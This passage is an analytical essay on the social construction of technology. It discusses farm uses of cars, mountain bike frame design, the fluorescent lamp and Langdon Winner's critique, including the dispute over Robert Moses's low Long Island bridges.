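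When the *Rural New Yorker* asked seven car makers about the practice in 1906, six were firmly against it, mainly because it could damage the engine or the differential, the gear that lets the two driven wheels turn at different speeds. Running the engine with one driven wheel on a jack and the other on the ground put great strain on the differential. Accessory firms sold kits that avoided the problem, including one for $35 that took power straight from the crankshaft. Kline and Pinch also counted 22 companies that made kits for turning a car into a tractor. Most of these appeared in 1917, when the war had made farm labour and horses scarce.

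Ford had enjoyed the publicity and called the Model T the "universal car", but it began opposing conversions as it brought out its own tractor and truck. In 1916 it told dealers that they would lose their dealerships if they converted its cars, and in 1918 it warned that owners who altered them would lose the warranty. By the early 1950s farmers had bought tractors and pickup trucks in large numbers and stopped using their cars as engines.

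Kline and Pinch say that manufacturers developed these new machines "partly in response" to what farmers had been doing. The evidence supports a partial influence but not much more. By their own account, the market for heavy petrol tractors had nearly collapsed in 1912, which was reason enough to design smaller ones. The war created the demand for trucks, and cheap government loans later helped farmers to buy tractors. The best evidence that the kits mattered is that a tractor makers' association asked the government in 1918 to ban them. This shows that the industry saw the kits as competition, but not that anyone designed a tractor differently because of how farmers had used their cars.

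The study is more revealing about the effects of technology on society, which SCOT had mostly not examined. Critics had feared that the car would ruin local churches and one-room schools. Kline and Pinch report that this complaint disappeared because the countryside did change as the critics had feared. Between 1920 and 1940, farm families started going to larger towns, schools and churches, a change that a determinist could fairly cite as evidence.

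Relations between men and women on the farm changed much less. Men did almost all the converting because people regarded skill with machinery as part of being a man, and using the car this way confirmed that idea. Kline and Pinch found one exception, a woman farmer who pulled a hay rake with her car in 1918. Women who drove could travel further, but they did not necessarily work less. One Ohio woman used the car to run a butter and egg round, visit her daughter in Cleveland and get home in time to serve supper.

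After this study, SCOT analysts no longer had to treat closure as final, and they had to ask how an artefact changed the groups that used it.

### Mountain bikes and the missing context

Three years earlier, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, Rosen (1993) had raised the more awkward possibility that some designs never settle. He used manufacturers' brochures, cycling magazines, sales figures and conversations with people in the trade.

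In the 1970s a group of riders in Marin County, California, fitted modern gears and motorcycle brake levers to old Schwinn children's bicycles and raced them down Mount Tamalpais. The first people to build new frames for this kind of riding copied the Schwinn's proportions. Other riders soon disagreed with those proportions, though only by a few degrees in the angles and a few inches in the lengths. Of the frame parts named in the table, the head tube holds the front fork, the seat tube holds the saddle, and the chainstays run back from the pedals to the rear wheel.

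| Bicycle | Head tube | Seat tube | Chainstays | Wheelbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early California mountain bike | 68° | 70° | 18.5 in | 44 in |
| Mountain bike, about 1989 | 71° | 73–74° | up to 17 in | 41–42 in |
| Typical racing bike | 73–74° | 73–74° | 16–17 in | 38 in |

The low angles of the California frame put the rider's weight well back and the front wheel well forward. Riders were therefore less likely to fly over the handlebars on fast descents, but the front wheel tended to lift off the ground on climbs. Riders in the logging country of the Northwest, who had to get over small logs, needed more control and preferred steeper frames. By about 1989 most makers had reached a compromise.

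So far SCOT explains the case well, with two groups, two sets of problems and a design that more or less suits everybody. But by 1992 manufacturers were varying the angles again, this time according to the rider's size. One designer told Rosen that the angles had nothing to do with the bike's performance. Rosen treated this as closure by redefinition of the problem and said the original terms of the dispute had been "entirely dismissed". That goes too far, since the Schwinn brochure he quotes for the same year still lists different angles for racing, sport and all-terrain bikes.

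Rosen's larger argument is about why the design kept changing. Traditional British firms joined their tubes inside lugs, metal sockets mass-produced at a fixed angle, so a new frame angle required changing the casting equipment. Taiwanese factories welded the tubes directly together and used computers to cut design work from days to minutes. They could make small batches of many different frames cheaply, and competing companies wanted new models to sell. Pinch and Bijker had left the wider context to their third stage, but in the case Rosen studied, it already affected how many designs there were to choose from and whether anyone in the industry wanted to settle on one.

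Rosen also thought Pinch and Bijker had described their relevant social groups too thinly. Women and elderly men made up more than half the adult population, yet Pinch and Bijker did not say in their 1984 paper how many of them cycled or which classes they came from. This is a fair criticism of that paper, though Rosen accepted that Bijker's later study of fluorescent lamps gave more detail. He added that manufacturers help create these groups. A company that sells one bike to "aggressive" racers and another to recreational riders is teaching its customers which kind of cyclist they are, so the analyst can't explain the bike simply by what those groups already wanted.

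Rosen's account of lugs and welding is convincing because it shows how a change in production led to a change in design. His broader claim, that mountain bikes are a product of "postmodernity", is much less convincing. He says that the industry matches the geographer David Harvey's account of postmodern economics "to an astonishing degree", but he declines to discuss whether postmodernity exists. He also says both that the new economy produced the mountain bike and that the mountain bike pushed the cycle industry into that economy. A determinist could use his best evidence to argue that bikes became more varied because new production technology made variety cheap.

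Rosen does cite one fact that is hard for a determinist to explain. In 1953 John Finley Scott, who later rode with the Marin County group, built a bicycle with knobbly tyres, derailleur gears and upright handlebars that closely resembled the off-road bikes of the 1970s, but no craze followed. Rosen suggests that mountain bikes caught on later because they reminded adults of the Schwinns they had ridden as children. This may be right, but Scott's machine was one enthusiast's own bicycle, whereas Lawson's Bicyclette was a commercial product that buyers turned down.

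Rosen admitted that the design of mountain bikes might still stabilize, and that their history would then look tidier than it did in 1993. People were still disputing the invention of the safety bicycle in 1900.

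## Winner's objection: the bridges of Long Island, the fluorescent lamp and the question of power

Rosen wanted Pinch and Bijker to say more about their social groups, but the political theorist Langdon Winner thought there was a much more fundamental problem. In a 1991 address to the Society for Philosophy and Technology, he criticized social constructivism in general, including SCOT and the work of the sociologist Steve Woolgar. Winner (1993) turned the address into a journal article, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. A black box is a device that people use without asking what goes on inside. The constructivists had opened it to look for the people who shaped the device, but Winner complained that their findings were of little help to anyone deciding which technologies to live with.

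Winner was not defending technological determinism. In his best-known essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he rejected both the naive version, which combines both determinist claims, and the opposite view, that technical things don't matter because social forces explain everything about them. He granted that the constructivists had shown that people have choices about technology, but he called this "the only helpful insight these studies offer" and thought the determinism they argued against was a straw man.

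Aibar (1996) answered Winner's 1991 address in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, arguing that determinism was still powerful outside universities and that officials in most countries, including Spain, used it to justify leaving decisions to experts. This is a fair reason to keep arguing against determinism, but it doesn't answer Winner's other complaints.

### Consequences, and people nobody counted

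Winner's plainest charge is that constructivists show an "almost total disregard for the social consequences" of technical choices. They explain why one design prevailed, but Winner says they seldom ask how it affected people's sense of self, their communities or everyday life. This is true of the 1984 bicycle study, which ends once the safety bicycle is standard and does not examine what women did with a machine they could finally ride. It is less true of later work. Kline and Pinch's study of farm cars, published three years after Winner's article, examined what the car changed in the countryside.

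Aibar replied that studying how society shapes technology complements the older research on technology's impacts. He gave the example of constructive technology assessment, whose practitioners try to influence a technology while engineers are still developing it, instead of predicting its effects and softening them afterwards. He also said that we have to reconsider the question of impacts once we stop treating technology and society as separate things. This second point is less helpful, because a worker who loses a job to a machine can reasonably ask what the machine did, even if nobody can clearly separate the machine from the firm that bought it.

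Winner also asked who decides which groups are relevant. Some people have no say in a design but have to live with the result, and some possibilities are never publicly debated. Political scientists had already raised this problem about studies of city government. A researcher who looks only at open disputes will miss the people who were too weak to start one.

Pinch and Bijker had partly guarded against this by counting opponents as relevant groups. But farm workers may attach no meaning to a harvesting machine that is still being designed, even though it will put them out of work in ten years. They therefore fail Pinch and Bijker's test of relevance when the design is easiest to change.

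Aibar thought Winner had overlooked concepts that deal with missing options, including Bijker's technological frame, which can show why a group never considered some of them. He also agreed that groups differ in power and that closure is usually not a democratic agreement. Even so, he argued that if people who were not engineers have shaped technologies in the past, nothing "in principle" prevents weaker groups from doing the same. This is true, but it doesn't give those groups the means to do so.

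Stewart Russell had made much of this argument in 1986, in a response to Pinch and Bijker's original paper. He wanted explanations of technical change to cover what groups could do about an artefact as well as what they thought of it. He also wanted analysts to place groups within the structure of society, especially the relation between employers and workers. Pinch and Bijker's reply appeared in the same journal issue. The notes on it in STS Infrastructures' *Science, relativism and the new sociology of technology* highlight the political consequences of relativism and Harry Braverman's theory that employers use machinery to take skill away from workers. So Pinch and Bijker knew about the problem of power seven years before Winner's article, but they still had no case study that used power as part of the explanation.

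### The lamp that saved too much electricity

Bijker supplied one in 1992 with a study of the fluorescent lamp, published in *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, which he edited with Law. In their introduction they remark that people seldom ask how professional, political or economic factors have affected the design of the things they use. The lamp is a good case because a commercial interest affected its design quite openly.

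General Electric and Westinghouse began selling fluorescent lamps in the United States in 1938, at first mainly for coloured and decorative lighting. The lamps gave much more light per watt than ordinary filament bulbs, which worried the electric utilities. Suppose a shop uses ten 100-watt bulbs and a fluorescent lamp gives twice as much light per watt:

| What the shop buys | Power used | Light compared with before | Electricity sold for lighting |
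|---|---|---|---|
| Filament bulbs | 1,000 W | Same | Same |
| Fluorescent lamps, to save money | 500 W | Same | Half |
| Fluorescent lamps, for brighter light | 1,000 W | Double | Same |

A shop that switched to fluorescent lamps to save electricity could halve what the utilities earned from lighting it, but they would lose nothing if the shop used the lamps to get more light. In 1939 the lamp makers and the utilities met at Nela Park, General Electric's lighting centre in Ohio, and agreed to promote a high-intensity daylight lamp. Bijker said that the fluorescent lamp was "invented" in its diffusion stage, because the companies decided at this meeting what kind of lamp it would be, when it was already on sale.

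The fluorescent lamp case is better evidence for SCOT than the high-wheeler, since the groups argued directly with each other and left records of what they wanted. It also shows that analysts can use SCOT to study power. In his 1995 book *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs*, Bijker used the case to develop a theory of power, which he defined as the capacity to get others to serve one's own ends. He argued that a settled meaning also has power, because it limits what people can later do with an artefact. Once everyone treats a lamp as a source of very bright light, a customer who wants a small electricity bill has to argue against the lamp's accepted purpose.

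But the study only partly answers Winner. The groups that settled the matter were large manufacturers and regional monopolies, which hardly anyone would have overlooked. The shopkeepers who paid the bills were not at Nela Park. A SCOT analyst can notice their absence, and the arithmetic shows what it might have cost them, but the method doesn't explain why they were absent or how the companies had become so powerful.

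### Deeper forces and the rules of play

Winner also complained that constructivists, by concentrating on the immediate needs and problems of particular groups, missed the slower economic and cultural forces that decide which groups exist and what they want. Marx and Lewis Mumford, the historian and critic of technology, had written about such forces. Constructivists usually answer that anyone who appeals to a deep force should show it at work in a particular case. Rosen's study of mountain bikes suggests that both sides have a point, since welding explained a good deal about the bikes while postmodernity explained very little.

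In 2002 Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman proposed a less vague way of including larger causes in SCOT. They said its explanations relied too much on groups' choices and too little on social structure, which they defined as the formal and informal rules of play that give some groups more resources than others and limit what each can do. They borrowed ideas from political economy and the sociology of organizations and wanted researchers to apply them to SCOT's existing concepts, including relevant social groups and closure.

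In the lamp case, patent law let General Electric control much of the lamp business, and the utilities had local monopolies on electricity. The lamp makers wanted the utilities' help in promoting lamps, and the utilities could not stop the new lamp from being sold, so both sides had a reason to compromise. But a shopkeeper who might save a few dollars a month had little reason to organize a campaign, while a utility stood to lose those few dollars from every shop in the city. The burden of organizing was enough to keep shopkeepers away, so nobody had to shut them out.

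This does explain why customers were absent from Nela Park. It can also be tested, because large buyers such as factories and government departments had much more to gain from cheap lighting than small shops did, and could complain more easily. If they got no more attention than the shops, that would count against the explanation. Without such a test, appeals to structure could become as circular as appeals to the technological frame, because the analyst would be finding out afterwards that the winners had the resources to win.

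### Can a relativist object to a machine?

Winner's main objection was that constructivists avoid moral and political judgement. He wanted the study of technology to provide "a standpoint or core of moral concerns" from which people could oppose a particular development. He thought constructivists could describe the many meanings a machine had for different people and go no further.

Aibar suspected that Winner's real target was relativism, and recalled hearing Karl Popper connect relativist views of science with the future fall of Western civilization. He answered that SCOT uses relativism only as a method for explaining success and failure, without implying that all technologies are equally acceptable. Bijker later took the same position in *How is technology made* (2010), describing constructivist studies as relativist only in method.

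This answers the charge that relativism makes judgement impossible. A historian can explain how slave traders designed their ships without approving of the trade, and a sociologist can do the same for a missile. But Aibar went further than his method allows when he argued that, because no single actor controls the development of a technology, "there is no privileged position" from which anyone could assess it objectively. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an inspector can find that a boiler is likely to explode even if many people shaped its design.

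He also said that weak groups need practical tools and resources more than moral advice, since they usually know their own interests well. This is often right, and a useful warning to philosophers. The argument fails when people don't know what a technology is doing to them. Workers who handled asbestos before they had heard about its dangers, for example, needed somebody else to investigate the consequences, which is what Winner had been asking for.

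Aibar argued that values enter a technology during design, but that its connection to those values can change later as other people get involved. He did not want to fall back on the idea that technology is neutral and only its use can be good or bad. He admitted that constructivists had so far paid too little attention to political questions. Some philosophers tried to fill this gap. Brey, in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, names Andrew Feenberg as one who borrowed constructivist ideas instead of merely attacking them. Feenberg's *Critical Constructivism* combines technology studies with Marxist theories of work and the critical theory of the Frankfurt School. Constructivists can therefore make political judgements, but Feenberg's grounds for them come largely from these other traditions.

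### Were the bridges built to keep people out?

In his most famous example, from the 1980 essay, Winner wrote that some two hundred overpasses on Long Island were unusually low because Robert Moses wanted to keep buses off his parkways. Moses directed much of New York's park and road building from the 1920s to the 1960s without ever holding elected office. In this account, people with cars could drive to Jones Beach, his seaside park, but poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on public transport, could not use the same roads. If the story is true, the low bridges kept excluding them long after Moses had lost his job.

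Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) found that the story rested on two interviews. Only one of the two men, Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, could have known what Moses wanted. He told Caro decades later that Moses had ordered him to build the bridges low. The other, a regional planner named Lee Koppelman, remembered buying a yardstick, measuring one bridge at eleven feet and concluding that the "old son of a gun" had done it on purpose.

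Joerges, a German sociologist, raised several objections:

- American parkways generally excluded commercial vehicles, including buses. He knew of one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where the bus companies had won a long argument.
- Engineers told him that higher bridges would have cost a great deal more.
- The parkways were not the only route. Long Island had had a railway since 1877 and also had plenty of ordinary roads.
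- In a 1951 report to the mayor, Moses himself complained that an 80-cent one-way fare was sending low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island instead.

Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York, agreed with Joerges. "Caro is wrong," he told the *Washington Post*, in an article excerpted in History News Network's *Fact Check*. He said the landscape architect in charge of the design had attributed the bridges' height to cost, and that people had always been able to reach Jones Beach by train and bus.

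Then Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, measured twenty original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway and compared them with twenty on other parkways of the period. He accepted that Moses was a bigot but had always doubted the story, as he explains at the start of his 2017 article, which appears in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports that the Southern State bridges were substantially lower. Eastbound, they averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and four were under eight feet. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had apparently been right.

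The measurements weaken Joerges's case considerably. Other parkways excluded buses too, and their builders also had reasons to save money, so neither the ban nor the cost explains by itself why Moses's bridges were lower. Shapiro also gave a reason why someone might want a low bridge when buses were already illegal. Legislation can change, but "you can't change a bridge after it's up," he told Caro (quoted in Ein Habar, 2023, *Path Dependence*). The measurements don't establish Moses's motive, however, and he may just have been keener than other builders to save money.

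Moses probably wanted the bridges low partly to keep buses out, though the only direct evidence is one man's memory. It is much less clear that the bridges kept many people from the beach. While the ban was in force, buses could not legally have used the parkway, whatever the height of its bridges. Caro wrote only that the bridges forced buses onto local roads and made the trip "discouragingly long and arduous." Moses also blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach, and according to Shapiro, Black groups found it very hard to get permits for chartered buses. Those decisions may have excluded more people than the bridges did.

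### What a bridge leaves open to interpretation

Woolgar had criticized the story in 1991 for a different reason. He thought Winner had presented one version of what the bridges did as fact, when a constructivist should study how people come to agree on such versions. In 1999 Woolgar and Geoff Cooper answered Joerges in the same journal issue as his article. They called the story an urban legend and argued that Joerges was wrong to treat it as something research could settle. In a passage that Joerges (1999) quotes in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, they joked that Winner's bridges were themselves artefacts, "deliberately designed to prevent the passage of interpretivist arguments."

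Teachers and writers kept repeating the story of Moses's low bridges because it seemed to prove its point at once, and Joerges collected versions in which the details had become badly distorted. In one, Moses was an architect, the parkways were the only way to the beach and Winner had discovered the low bridges himself. Joerges replied that he had never claimed to know Moses's true intentions and was mainly concerned with how carelessly social scientists used such parables.

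But Woolgar and Cooper went too far in treating the story as impossible to resolve. Campanella doubted it at first but changed his mind after taking some measurements. His evidence makes some versions of the story more likely than others, though it doesn't settle everything.

Some facts about the bridges also don't depend on how anyone interprets their purpose. In April 2018 a coach bringing students back from spring break hit an overpass on the Southern State Parkway that was too low for it. Ein Habar reports that six passengers were seriously hurt and 37 others had lesser injuries. The police said the driver evidently didn't know about the parkway system.

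Albena Yaneva, an architectural theorist, criticized both sides in a conversation published in Garutti's *Talking About Devious Design*. She said that Winner reduced the bridge to its height and its politics to racial discrimination, while Woolgar wrote as though only the interpretation of the bridge ever changed. She proposed following the bridge through design, use, accidents and repairs. Finding out who got to the beach would then mean studying fares, permits and timetables as well as the bridge itself.

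### Winner without the bridges

Winner's thesis doesn't depend on Moses. James (2015), writing on a mailing list for historians of computing, pointed out that only three paragraphs of the 1980 essay are about the bridges. He thought Winner's argument about nuclear power was stronger. Winner argued that some technologies require a particular kind of authority, or at least fit it very well. A state with nuclear plants, for example, has to guard dangerous material, and so needs a central government able to police it strictly. This is plausible for guards and secrecy around plutonium, but it is too strong as a claim about whole political systems, since France has run dozens of reactors and remained a democracy.

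Winner's better example is the tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s, along with tougher tomatoes that could survive it. The machine was so expensive that it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner did not think anyone had plotted these losses. The researchers had worked for years on the problems of large growers, and their results favoured those growers.

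The harvester supports the claim that technology changes society, but not the claim that it develops by its own logic. Another research programme might have produced a smaller machine or a different tomato. SCOT is well suited to explaining why this one didn't, provided the analyst includes the pickers and small farmers who had no influence on the design. Winner adds that the analysis should continue after closure, because most of them learned only then how the design would affect them.

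American city motorways fit this pattern on a much larger scale. According to Ein Habar, manufacturers of cars, petrol, cement and rubber lobbied for the Interstate Highway System mainly for economic reasons. Planners ran its urban sections where they expected the least political resistance, mostly through poor Black districts, and displaced about a million people. This effect can be established without relying on an engineer's recollection.

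The motorways also test Aibar's optimistic claim that people can always reopen a black box if they do enough work. Cities have indeed begun to remove motorways, despite what Shapiro said about bridges. But when New Haven, Connecticut, removed an expressway, the project concentrated on attracting business with tax cuts. Ein Habar found that it did almost nothing for nearby residents and mainly brought more commuters' cars into the city.
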